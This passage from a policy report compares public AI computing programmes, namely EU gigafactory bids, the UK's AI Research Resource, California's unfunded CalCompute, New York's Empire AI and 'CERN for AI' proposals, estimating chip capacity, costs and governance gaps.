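| Hochtief | Preparing a bid in October, but has since lost two partners |

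More is publicly known about the Nordic and Baltic group than about the others. Stan (2026) reported on 16 November, in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, that the group plans linked sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia, and a fourth at an undecided location in Sweden. Nokia would supply the network between them, while Nscale and Verda would provide platforms for training and running models. Nscale is British, so it can take part but could not be the coordinator.

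A design like this would divide the public share among several sites, because the EU would buy time at each in proportion to its chips. In the JU's example, a project has 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another, so four-fifths of the EU money goes to the first site and one-fifth to the second. This may suit four governments that each want computing at home. At least one site must eventually reach 75,000 H100e, but a team training one large model would still have to split the work between sites hundreds of kilometres apart or use only the public share at the largest.

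German bids have been less stable. Polarise (2026), a Düsseldorf cloud company, announced in August that it would join a bid. In October, *Bericht* (2026), a German financial news item, relayed a Handelsblatt report that the construction group Hochtief was preparing its own. On 4 December, the day after Lot 2 closed, *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026) relayed another Handelsblatt report that Vodafone and the web-hosting company Ionos had left Hochtief's group. Bidders have to show that they or their partners have run a data centre and sold computing services from it, so losing a telecoms company and a cloud provider could hurt Hochtief's chances. No public list of Lot 2 bidders had appeared by 5 December.

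The JU requires relatively little experience for projects of this size. A consortium must have built and operated at least one data centre with 5 megawatts for its computing equipment in the past three years, and its members must have a combined turnover above €200 million a year. A large gigafactory should eventually supply 150 megawatts, thirty times as much. The low entry requirements let newer European companies compete, and experience also counts in the scoring, but some bidders may never have managed anything close to what they propose.

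### Is there enough demand?

The JU's argument for private leadership starts with cost. Seven sites at €4 billion to €5 billion each would cost €28 billion to €35 billion, far more than the EU has set aside. The JU therefore wants a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" in which governments reduce investors' risk by buying early, and it expects this to attract more than €20 billion of private money. Sites that can cover their own costs should also last longer than those that need a subsidy every year. If the private money arrives, Europe will get several times as much computing capacity as the public budget alone could buy.

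The guarantee is large enough to help finance the first phase. At Colossus prices, 40,000 H100e cost about €1.4 billion, and the public sector promises to spend €400 million over five years. Banks will often lend against such income. But if the site sold every H100e-hour at €2, it would earn about €700 million a year, with €80 million coming from the public sector, so the operator's profit depends almost entirely on other customers.

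Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, doubts that an EU gigafactory would have enough customers. His company has sold out the first stage of its own AI data centre in Munich and is adding more chips. Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* puts the expansion at 20 megawatts and nearly €250 million. But a full data centre of 20 megawatts is weak evidence that one of 150 megawatts would also fill up, and Höttges has set conditions for a gigafactory because he thinks the tender promises too little use of the machines. As a potential bidder, he gains if governments agree to buy more. Still, his company is spending its own money where it sees customers, so its caution about a far larger site deserves some weight.

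Open Future expects American companies to fill much of the gap. It cites the Commission's impact assessment for the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which says that operators of new European data centres often lease their space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because contracts with these companies bring a faster return. Gigafactory operators will have the same incentive. The diversification plan that the tender requires does not by itself create European customers.

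Governments would get computing time for the public money, so it would not simply be a gift to the American companies. If the price is fair, an anchor customer benefits mainly because the site's developer found it easier to finance. The objection is stronger on independence, because Europe could end up with seven sites where its own authorities control about a tenth of the chips and American firms control most of the rest.

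Open Future argues that by building first, the EU is also steering European AI towards computing on a scale it may not need. The tender gives this some support. Public buyers have reserved 40% to 50% of their own computing time for ready-made services such as chatbots, document analysis and translation, which do not need 75,000 H100e in one place. Smaller sites nearer the users could provide these services, and might be easier to connect to the electricity grid.

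These services could also serve as a European fallback if a foreign supplier withdrew its models. About 23,000 H100e across seven countries could run good open-weight models for many officials and hospital staff. Spreading out the chips helps for this purpose, because one fault or power cut could not stop the whole service. The authorities would need a right to take over more of each site in an emergency, and the "best-efforts" clause for large jobs is a poor substitute for that right.

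The bids should provide better evidence of demand than outsiders have now, because bidders must show customer interest, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts. If the JU published how much of that demand comes from European organisations, even as one percentage per site, governments could check Open Future's suspicion before they decide on the remaining €4 billion.

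## Owning national machines: the UK's AI Research Resource

The British state buys its main AI machines outright and has universities run them. These machines form the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which opened in July 2025 and is free for its users. Because the state owns them, it can decide who uses every chip, whereas the EU will control only about a tenth of a gigafactory.

### The machines in service

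Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol supplies most of the capacity, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, or about 5,400 H100e. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips. Based on Intel's published speeds, each is equivalent to a little over 0.8 of an H100, so Dawn adds roughly 850 H100e. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament in April 2026 that neither machine had grown since the launch.

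Cambridge has since gained a third machine. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to increase capacity there sixfold by the spring, according to the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*. The money paid for Zenith, which Dell built with AMD's MI355X chips. The project ran a few months late. The university launched Zenith in June, and early users got access in August, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*.

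Zenith's size is harder to estimate because its backers had not revealed the exact specifications at launch (BeBeez, 2026). Six times Dawn would be about 5,100 H100e, nearly as much as Isambard-AI. But £36 million (about $48 million) would buy only about 1,400 H100e at the price xAI paid for Colossus. Newer chips cost less for the same arithmetic, which would explain part of the difference. The "sixfold" figure may also come from comparing Zenith's speed at 4 bits with Dawn's at 16, since Dawn's chips have no 4-bit mode. According to Capacity's *AMD powers 41pc of new Top500 systems*, Zenith's two systems came 67th and 68th in the June 2026 TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by 64-bit speed.

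On these estimates, the whole AIRR has between 7,700 and 10,600 H100e. The government could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the number of chips in Zenith.

### Who gets the time

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state research funder, runs most of the access routes to AIRR. The table lists the current routes from Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, an earlier call for scientific projects advertised in C2D3's *AI Research Resource Compute Opportunity*, and the offer to start-ups from Sovereign AI, a state-backed investment fund.

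| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours | Chips this would keep busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 in three months | 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations registered in the UK | Up to 20,000 in three months | 9 |
| AI for Science call (closed December 2025) | Researchers in priority fields | 200,000 to 1 million | 23 to 114 for a year |
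| AI open access call (closed July 2026) | Teams working in priority fields | 50,000 to 1.4 million in 6 or 12 months | 6 to 160 for a year |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups that the fund selects | Up to 1 million | 114 for a year |

These grants are large by public standards. A full Gateway award is about 420 H100e-days, compared with an estimated average of 300 for all projects in the American NAIRR pilot. The largest open access award is nearly 200 times that average, but at 40% utilisation it would provide only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thousandth of the estimate for today's largest training runs.

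UKRI awards computing time but no money, so a research group needs a separate grant to pay its staff. Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The awards must also comply with subsidy law, because free computing time is a valuable benefit to a company.

For one type of larger award, UKRI expected applicants to have used a small award first. If they hadn't, it treated the first month of their project as a trial and held back the remaining hours until they had shown that the work was feasible at scale. This seems fairer to newcomers than the American practice of looking for past experience, and it wastes little machine time. UKRI also tried distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. This finds reviewers quickly, but it means that applicants judge their competitors.

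The UK government has reserved some of the capacity for its own priorities. Its 2025 roadmap let the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, which runs the £500 million fund, decide how to use the time reserved for them, but did not specify how large their shares would be. In June 2026 the government doubled the AIRR time available to companies the fund backs, according to its publication *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

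Start-ups could soon take up much of the resource. If Isambard-AI ran without interruption, it would provide about 48 million GPU-hours a year. Twenty start-ups with a million hours each would use 42% of that, while the whole open access call had a budget of up to 8 million hours, or 17% (UKRI, *AI open access call*). London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated AIRR for the government, found that capacity had met demand in the first period, but saw signs that the machines were becoming a constraint, particularly because of Sovereign AI's allocations (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). A promising start-up can raise money to rent chips, but most academic groups cannot, so the government should at least publish how the hours are divided.

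### What "twentyfold" means

The government promised in the roadmap to raise AIRR's capacity from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 by 2030. It did not state the numerical precision, but the 2025 figure matches the 8-bit speed of Isambard-AI alone, so it seems to exclude Dawn. That speed is for the mode that skips zeros and is about twice what the machine could reach in ordinary training.

The inflated baseline matters only if officials measure the 2030 machines differently. Measured the same way, 420 exaFLOPS means about 106,000 H100e, close to the 109,000 that 20 copies of Isambard-AI would have. But chip makers now advertise speeds at 4 bits. About 21,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips would reach 420 exaFLOPS at that precision with the same zero-skipping trick, though they equal only 53,000 H100e. The government could halve the real expansion and still announce that it had met the target. It should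 restate the target in H100e, or at least specify the precision.

Whether the money is enough depends mostly on chip prices. The roadmap sets aside about £250 million for AI computing at the start and about £750 million from 2027. If AIRR now has roughly 9,000 H100e, it needs another 100,000. To buy them with £750 million, or about $1 billion, the government could pay at most $10,000 per H100e, compared with the roughly $35,000 xAI paid in early 2025. Prices would have to fall by about 27% a year for four years. That is plausible given how fast chips have improved, though the present shortage of chips and memory makes it less certain. Even at $10,000 per H100e, nothing would be left for a building or a power connection.

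Britain would fall further behind the private laboratories even if it achieved its planned twentyfold increase in capacity over five years. That is about 1.8-fold a year, the same rate at which public capacity in Epoch AI's dataset grew while companies overtook it. If OpenAI has 6 million H100e at the end of 2026 and its fleet only doubles each year after that, Britain's 109,000 H100e would be about 0.1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2030.

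### Two projects with the same price

Most of the expansion depends on one machine, a £750 million AI supercomputer that ministers announced in June 2026 and that will join AIRR in 2030. Although ministers called the money new, it is probably the £750 million already in the roadmap, because the technology ministry's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (DSIT, 2026), published the same day, still gives the total investment in AIRR as "over £1 billion".

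The machine will combine several kinds of chip. Of the £750 million, £400 million is for specialised chips, including £150 million for new designs that run finished models. The government is buying these through an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets an agreed specification. The ministry planned to award this money in the summer. On 7 December, it awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to the British firms Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026).

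This may be good industrial policy, because young chip companies struggle to find a first customer, but it is a riskier way to build a research machine. Researchers will have to adapt their software to unfamiliar hardware, and a start-up may deliver late or fail. The specialised chips will also be of little use for training models. The remaining £350 million would buy about 47,000 H100e at $10,000 each, so the part of AIRR suited to training might grow tenfold instead of twentyfold.

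The other project is the Next National Supercomputing Service at the University of Edinburgh, which has a separate budget of up to £750 million. It will replace ARCHER2, the current national machine for modelling and simulation, which climate scientists and materials researchers use for work that needs 64-bit arithmetic. The new machine will also be able to run AI, but the government treats it as a complement to AIRR, so it should not count towards the twentyfold target. Anyone adding up the announcements could count the same £750 million twice or mistake the two machines for one.

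### A machine cancelled and revived

Edinburgh's machine also shows how reversing a decision can set a state back by years. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose the city for an £800 million exascale computer, one that reaches an exaFLOPS at 64-bit precision. Labour won the election the following July and shelved the project in August, along with a further £500 million for AIRR, saying its predecessor had never budgeted for either. The university had already spent £31 million on a building to house the machine. Salmon notes that the parties argued for a long time about whether the money had been there.

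Labour revived the plan in its June 2025 spending review. The roadmap a month later set the opening for early 2027, but in June 2026 the government was still preparing to launch the tender, so that date looks out of reach. By the time the machine opens, researchers will have waited more than three years since the first announcement, and private companies will no longer consider it large.

Isambard-AI and Dawn survived the same change of government. According to Hansard, Isambard-AI was already under construction in July 2024, and some 400 of Dawn's chips were serving early users. Cancelling them would have saved little. A programme is safest once contracts are signed and chips are on site, which is a reason to buy in several stages rather than promise one big machine for a distant year.

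The 2030 AI supercomputer faces the same danger, because the next general election is due by August 2029. The government's leadership has already changed once. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* is now officially labelled as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade has taken over AIRR. The new ministers have kept the chip commitment, but most of the £750 million could still be revised. The roadmap also noted that most public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months and promised multi-year funding and regular replacement of old machines, but only a signed contract would bind a later government to those promises.

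### What ownership gains

Isambard-AI shows that a state can build quickly. The government chose Bristol as the site in September 2023, and the full machine opened 22 months later. The speed was partly due to using prefabricated modules instead of a conventional data centre. London Economics called the speed of setting up AIRR "remarkable" compared with the years that public infrastructure usually takes. The private company xAI was faster still, installing the first 100,000 chips of Colossus in about four months. But a gigafactory operator has 18 months to open after signing, which is close to Isambard-AI's 22, so public ownership need not mean a much longer wait.

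An owner can also give one team the whole machine. In three months at 40% utilisation, Isambard-AI could complete a training run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight times what the largest open access award allows. This is close to outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Nobody else could use the machine during the run, and the resulting model would be years behind the frontier. The run might still be worthwhile for a specialised scientific model or a study of how methods change with scale.

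The government has prepared for some of this. It says in the roadmap that it will use AIRR to respond to public health threats and security emergencies. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* warns one group of AI fellows that priority work may interrupt their computing jobs, and offers them notice and help with rescheduling. A national fallback would need the same right to interrupt every user's jobs, preferably without having to give notice.

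Whether an owned machine is cheaper than a rented one depends on how busy it is:

cost per useful hour = K / (43,800 × b) + e

K is the price paid per H100e, 43,800 is the number of hours in five years, b is the share of those hours the chip spends working, and e is the hourly cost of electricity and staff per H100e. The first stage of AIRR cost £250 million for about 6,300 H100e, or about £40,000 each. A reasonable guess for e is £0.36, assuming electricity costs £0.20 per kilowatt-hour and there are 50 staff.

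A machine that is busy 90% of the time then costs £1.37 per useful hour, and one that is busy half the time costs £2.19. Renting costs about £1.46 an hour at $1.95, the estimated bulk price after the 2026 rise. On these figures, owning is cheaper only if the machine is busy more than about 83% of the time. The £250 million may include some running costs, in which case owning would cost less than estimated here, and a university renting a few chips would pay well above the bulk price. Owning a busy machine therefore saves a modest amount, and control is the better reason to own.

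That control has limits, because American companies supply the chips in all three machines. Hazell is right that when a country rents AI services from abroad, someone else can switch them off. The risk to owned hardware is less immediate, because Isambard-AI would keep running for a while after an export ban. Using chips from Nvidia, Intel and AMD protects the UK against trouble at one company, but not against a US government decision to restrict exports.

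### What ownership costs

The machines have fallen quickly in the rankings, although they have not become slower. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500 between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th, according to Salmon. A company that rents computing can move to newer chips when its contract ends, whereas a public owner has to persuade the treasury to pay for new machines.

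Electricity may delay the expansion more than money. Adding 100,000 H100e would take about 106 megawatts at the efficiency of the chips OpenAI used in 2025, or perhaps half that with 2029 chips. Even private developers can struggle to get a grid connection of this size. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) describes a British start-up's site, planned to grow from 50 to 90 megawatts, that may not have enough power until the next decade. The government needs to reserve a grid connection years before it chooses the chips.

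Public machines need skilled people to build and run them. Zenith took the University of Cambridge's computing team 18 months of "intense work", according to the university's *Zenith*, and using a mixture of chips adds to the work. Most code written for Nvidia chips runs on Zenith unchanged. However, the university warns in its user guide that torchrun, a common tool for starting large training jobs, fails when a job spans several servers, and recommends other tools. Expert users can work around such faults in an afternoon, but newcomers may lose weeks of a three-month award. The 2030 machine will have more types of chip, some from companies that have never supplied a supercomputer.

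The government intends to own only part of AIRR. It wants to rent cloud computing for sudden peaks in demand and for running finished models, and it opened a call for cloud time in July 2026. It may also let private partners design, build and operate future machines. That would save capital, but if a partner operated the 2030 machine, the contract would have to guarantee the government the control that makes ownership worthwhile.

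### How much of the need it meets

Technopolis, another consultancy working for the government, estimated that the UK now needs 33 to 40 billion H100-hours of AI computing a year, and that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand for advanced computing. Salmon's article gives both figures, but they cannot describe the same thing. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours a year, roughly a hundred times what Isambard-AI can provide. The 15% may reflect answers to a survey that, as Technopolis acknowledged, probably over-represented existing users of national machines.

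The estimate of total demand also looks too high. It implies 3.8 million H100e running continuously for Britain, nearly a quarter of all the AI chips running in the world at the end of 2025. If it is right, AIRR meets 0.2% to 0.3% of demand. Technopolis expects demand to reach 1.1 trillion hours by 2031, of which the fully expanded AIRR would meet less than 0.1%. Planners would do better to count the good applications that UKRI turns away and the hours those teams asked for.

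The Commons science committee and the Oxford researchers both warned that Britain may not be able to rely on others for its AI. In its roadmap, the government says public machines will always be a small share of the total. It expects private investors to build most of the 6 gigawatts of AI data centres it thinks the country needs by 2030, and defines sovereignty as being able to act independently where it matters most. This approach is sensible for research and public services but does less to address the worry about foreign control.

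Ministers do not seem to expect AIRR to rival the frontier laboratories. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) describes a grassroots approach to funding, based on the view that the country cannot win by outspending big technology companies. The Oxford and UCL laboratories may find cheaper methods, and AIRR is large enough to test them at moderate scale.

Consultants hired by the responsible department carried out both evaluations of the programme. London Economics' survey also relied on people who had received free computing time and were unlikely to call it a waste. An examination by the National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, would be more credible, and would be especially useful before the government commits the rest of the £750 million.

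### Who answers for the machines

AIRR passes the first part of the accountability test more easily than the American pool or the gigafactories. Ministers choose the priority fields and answer for them in Parliament. A written parliamentary question was enough to obtain the chip counts for Isambard-AI and Dawn. The open routes publish their criteria and limits, so applicants know what they are competing for.

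The reserved shares are harder to scrutinise. Sovereign AI chooses which companies to invest in and which of them get machine time, and the state may also be their customer. Sovereign AI invested in Fractile in November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), and less than four weeks later the government awarded Fractile part of the chip contract. Fractile is one of the country's strongest chip designers, so there may be nothing wrong with this. But when the state invests in a firm, buys from it and gives it free computing, it should publish how the bidders scored and let the losers challenge the decision.

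The AI Security Institute depends less on the laboratories when it publishes its work because it has reserved machine time, but it still needs their permission to test unreleased models.

The operator of a public machine can stop any job on it, which the EU's governance bodies will not be able to do at a gigafactory. But ministers would be judging projects they may have chosen themselves, and the test requires someone outside the programme with legal power and a duty to give reasons. The lack of an independent judge hardly matters while the largest award is a thousandth of a frontier training run. Parliament should create that independent power before any minister gives a single project the whole of the 2030 machine.

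## Passing a law before finding the money: California's CalCompute

California has had a law describing a public AI computing cluster, called CalCompute, since September 2025, but the cluster still has no chips or budget. The people who are supposed to design it cannot start until the Legislature appropriates money.

### Two bills, one year apart

State Senator Scott Wiener first proposed CalCompute in February 2024 as part of SB 1047. Most of the bill dealt with private developers. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million, would have had to assess its risks before release, keep the ability to shut it down and submit to yearly audits. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, a group that campaigns for the cluster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

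Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and ignored how people used them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). His objection did not concern CalCompute, which failed with the rest of the bill.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. An early version, preserved in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), contained little besides CalCompute and protection for whistleblowers. It already said that the CalCompute section would take effect only after an appropriation. This condition probably helped the bill pass, because legislators could vote for a public cluster without funding it. Later versions added reporting duties for developers, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

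On the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the California director of the Economic Security Project, whose affiliate co-sponsored the bill, said that "we have an investment in the computing power" (Economic Security Project, *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53*, 2025). The claim was premature because the law provided no funding.

### What the law provides

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places a consortium of 14 unpaid members inside the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency's secretary appoints eight of them, four from the University of California (UC) and other research institutions and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

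The consortium's only job is to write a framework for CalCompute. The agency must send it to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and the consortium then dissolves. The report has to cover:

- the public, private and non-profit cloud computing that California already has
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible sources of money
- its governance and operation
- the rules for using it, including how to choose users and projects
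- the state's technology workforce, and fair ways to strengthen it
- any proposed partnerships or contracts with outside organisations
- ways to give priority to the existing public-sector workforce.

The members would have less freedom than this list suggests. CalCompute must include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", with staff to run it and help its users, and the consortium must make reasonable efforts to place it within UC. The law does not specify the owner, but the wording seems to rule out a programme that only borrows machines, like NAIRR, or only buys time in private data centres, as the EU plans. California has therefore committed to an approach with high upfront costs before anyone has measured the demand.

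The law also does not pay for construction. The Legislature would have to appropriate money for the report and later a far larger sum for the machine. The coalition's list of steps needed before CalCompute can be built includes the first appropriation, the appointments and the report, but not the second appropriation.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The Government Operations Agency estimated that the report would cost $2.5 million, mostly for contract workers, but could not break the figure down. The Assembly committee thought that less than $1 million might be enough.

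Even so, the state budget for 2026–27 appears to contain no money for CalCompute. The text of the Budget Act in GovBuddy's *AB 109* (2026), which Newsom approved on 29 June, divides the agency's $29 million among its secretary's office, three education programmes and a new civil rights office, with no line for CalCompute. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May lists the agency's outstanding requests, and none is for CalCompute.

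Money for CalCompute could have come through another part of the budget, such as UC's, or through the California Legislature's *AB113* (2026), a later bill that amends the Budget Act, but this seems unlikely because there is no sign that the governor asked for it. He did ask for money to carry out a different part of SB 53. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's agenda for 23 April lists a request for a permanent post and $360,000 at the Department of Technology, which must annually review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers.

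A shortage of money does not fully explain the omission. The same budget gives $4 million to the Learning Lab, a grant scheme for college teaching, although the Legislature's analyst had advised rejecting that request, partly because the state expects deficits. The state could probably have found $2.5 million for CalCompute too if someone senior had wanted it.

In spring 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition wrote that nobody had been appointed to the consortium and that it could not form without an appropriation. The statute confirms the second point, since the whole CalCompute section "shall become operative only upon an appropriation". An official report by 1 January is therefore very unlikely, but the agency will not break the law by missing that date because the deadline will not have taken effect. If the Legislature funds the consortium in the next budget, which starts in July 2027, it will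 also have to set a new date for the report.

The coalition, which also uses the name CalCompute, may still produce a report. It has been seeking about $13,700 from donors, $10,000 of it to rent computing time and the rest for AI writing and research tools. It plans to cover the topics in the statute and deliver the report by 1 January. This could save a future consortium some time, but the coalition is campaigning for the cluster, so legislators should not treat its findings on cost and demand as neutral.

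### New York began with a machine

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a similar programme, Empire AI, in early 2024, around the time Wiener introduced SB 1047. Its first machine, Alpha, was running at the University at Buffalo by October. Support from the Simons Foundation, a charity that funds science, let researchers use Alpha while the state planned the rest of Empire AI.

CalCompute has no budget for running costs. New York's Empire AI, by comparison, now has ten member institutions and more than $500 million in public and private money, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). Under an expansion that Hochul proposed in 2025, the state would provide $90 million for equipment and buildings, new members would bring $50 million of private money, and the State University of New York would pay $25 million over ten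 years towards running costs, according to Empire AI's *Press Releases*.

The machines are small. RPI's *Empire AI* lists 144 H100s and 48 H200s in Alpha. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so Alpha has 192 H100e. The second machine, Beta, cost $40 million and was fully online by August 2026. It has 288 Nvidia B200 chips, according to UAlbany's *Empire AI Beta*. At Epoch AI's rate for the GB200, that is about 730 H100e, less than a seventh of Isambard-AI's total.

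Hochul's office and UBNow (2026), the Buffalo campus newspaper, both say Beta has 11 times Alpha's training capacity. In 8-bit arithmetic the increase is closer to fourfold, or sevenfold if Beta is compared with the 104 chips Alpha had at first. The 11-fold figure may be based on a lower precision or on a test in which faster links between chips raise the score.

The programme fell behind schedule despite having the money. RPI expected Beta in April 2026, while Columbia University's *Empire AI* gave the end of May. Gamma, the permanent centre, has a longer delay. Empire AI once described it as on schedule for 2026, but Hochul's office now expects the building by the end of 2027, and Columbia expects the full system in the first half of 2028. New York built in stages, so its researchers have two working machines while they wait.

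Alpha has supported more than 130 projects, and over 300 were waiting for Beta at its launch. If 300 projects shared Beta equally, each would get about 890 H100e-days a year, three times the estimated average NAIRR grant. But Empire AI serves researchers at its member institutions, so it does little for start-ups or colleges outside the group. Columbia also warns its researchers not to put sensitive data, such as patient records, on the system, which rules out some medical work.

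### What $500 million would buy

Beta's price works out at about $139,000 per chip, including the other equipment, or $55,000 per H100e, close to what Britain paid for the first stage of AIRR. A state that also wants to run its machine for five years can afford

N = (B − S) / (K + 43,800 × w × p)

Here N is the number of H100e, B is the budget, S is the cost of staff, K is the purchase price per H100e, w is the power each H100e draws in kilowatts, p is the price of a kilowatt-hour, and 43,800 is the number of hours in five years. The table assumes 50 staff at $200,000 a year each, or $50 million over five years, and electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Both assumptions are guesses. The value of w is 0.83 kilowatts, from Epoch AI's figures for the GB200. In the last row, rent replaces the purchase price and the cost of electricity.

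| How the state spends $500 million | H100e for five years | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Buys at Empire AI Beta's price ($55,000) | 7,200 | 13 months |
| Buys at the Colossus price ($35,000) | 10,600 | 9 months |
| Rents at $1.95 per H100e-hour | 5,300 | 18 months |

These figures exclude the cost of a building. If one cost $50 million, the figure in the first row would fall by about 800 H100e. California would probably pay something between the two purchase prices, because it would be buying far more chips than New York did for Beta but far fewer than xAI did.

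The last column uses 10²⁶ FLOP because SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that. At Beta's price, $500 million would buy a machine with 7,200 H100e, which would need 13 months to reach that threshold with every chip on one job at 40% utilisation. The largest private training runs now probably use about 20 times as much compute as the threshold. The machine would have less than 1% of the computing capacity OpenAI used for research and training at the end of 2025.

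The same machine would be ample for ordinary research. If its chips were in use 80% of the time, it could provide about 7,000 grants of NAIRR's average size each year.

### What a state could add

CalCompute would be too small to "dilute this concentrated market" in cloud computing, which is what the Economic Security Project hopes it will do. Even 10,600 H100 equivalents is less than 0.1% of the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025. The better argument for the cluster is that it would give start-ups and small colleges access to computing power.

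The coalition also argues that a public platform could offer small institutions stable terms for working with health and education records, which are expensive to handle under privacy law. This would be useful, but Empire AI's restriction shows that public ownership does not guarantee it. CalCompute would have to budget for secure systems and certification from the beginning.

Critics can fairly ask whether California needs another programme, since its researchers can already apply for federal machines through NAIRR, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) helps to run. SDSC also operates a shared network called CENIC AIR with CENIC, which connects the state's campuses. By March 2026 the network had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses, according to SDSC (2026). The colleges own the hardware, and SDSC and CENIC do the specialist work. The GPUs are spread too widely for a large training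 run, and some may be much weaker than an H100. But the network already reaches community colleges and the California State University, which a single cluster inside UC might neglect. CalCompute could add a few thousand modern chips to it without setting up a separate system for users and support.

California's public colleges and universities are exploring their own AI services instead of waiting for the consortium. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the community colleges want $21 million from the state next year for a more independent AI network. That is more than eight times the estimated cost of the CalCompute report. UC is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal, and has just announced another deal to give students ChatGPT. If each system builds its own service, the state could pay for several small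 data centres and still have no machine large enough for serious research.

The cost to UC is another concern. The Assembly committee warned that running CalCompute would put "potentially significant" pressure on the state's general budget, but could not say how much. The law would let UC accept private donations for the cluster, as Empire AI did for Alpha. Donors are usually more willing to pay for a new machine than for its ongoing electricity bills, so the state should commit money for running costs before anyone orders chips.

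California's plan has one governance advantage over the other programmes. Workers and public-interest groups would hold six of the consortium's 14 seats and would help write the access rules before the machine existed. However, the consortium dissolves once it has reported, and the statute doesn't guarantee these groups a seat on whatever body runs CalCompute. The statute also has no provisions for appeals, the freedom to publish or a power to stop a dangerous project, so the framework would have to supply all of these.

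A small public machine could also support the rest of SB 53. The law requires developers with revenues above $500 million to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models, normally every three months. This gives California some confidential information about withheld models, but the law does not give officials access to them. Specialists with a few hundred chips could still run similar tests on open-weight models and judge whether a developer's summary was plausible.

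The Legislature could measure demand before it pays for a cluster. Renting 500 H100e for a year would cost about $8.5 million at $1.95 an hour each. The state could offer this time to UC, the other college systems and small firms through CENIC AIR, and record how many good applications it turned away and how many hours the successful applicants used. The rental and the $2.5 million report would together cost about half what the community colleges are requesting.

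## Founding a public laboratory: the proposals for a CERN for AI

A public laboratory would employ the people who build AI models, whereas the American, European, British and Californian programmes mostly give machine time to researchers who work for someone else. A laboratory's permanent staff remember which experiments failed. Its director can set one research programme, drop weaker projects and put most of the chips into one model. A team with exclusive use of 10,000 H100e for a year can complete a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

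Advocates usually call such a laboratory a "CERN for AI". *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, quotes European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who proposed in 2024 to pool Europe's AI resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN". People who call for a "CERN for AI" often want quite different institutions.

### What CERN is

In 1953, twelve European states signed the treaty that created CERN. About 25 member states now fund it in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. They share one main instrument, the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes particles together in a 27-kilometre ring. CERN has about 2,700 staff, most of whom build and run the machines. Thousands of visiting scientists, paid by their own universities, design the experiments and analyse the data. The treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to make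 its results public.

A strict copy of CERN would therefore look more like a very large shared instrument with good engineers than like OpenAI. Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* calls the CERN treaty a "tried-and-tested model" for big science, and parts of it would suit AI well. Member states commit money for decades, so staff can plan beyond the next budget, and together they build in one place what none of them could afford alone. The rules on publication and military work would be much harder to copy, because there are buyers for AI research.

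### Four different laboratories

The open-science version is closest to the original. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the case of Holger Hoos, a professor of AI at RWTH Aachen University, and his colleague Morten Irgens. They want a single European centre with talent, machines and long-term public funding, and they warn against diluting or repackaging the idea. CERN's members pay it roughly €1.3 billion a year. If a centre had the same income and spent half of it renting chips at €2 an hour, it would have about 37,000 H100e, or one and a half times JUPITER's capacity. That would be enough to support a lot of good science but not a frontier model.

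The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants a European competitor to the American companies. Its plan is the most detailed of the four and the only one with a full budget.

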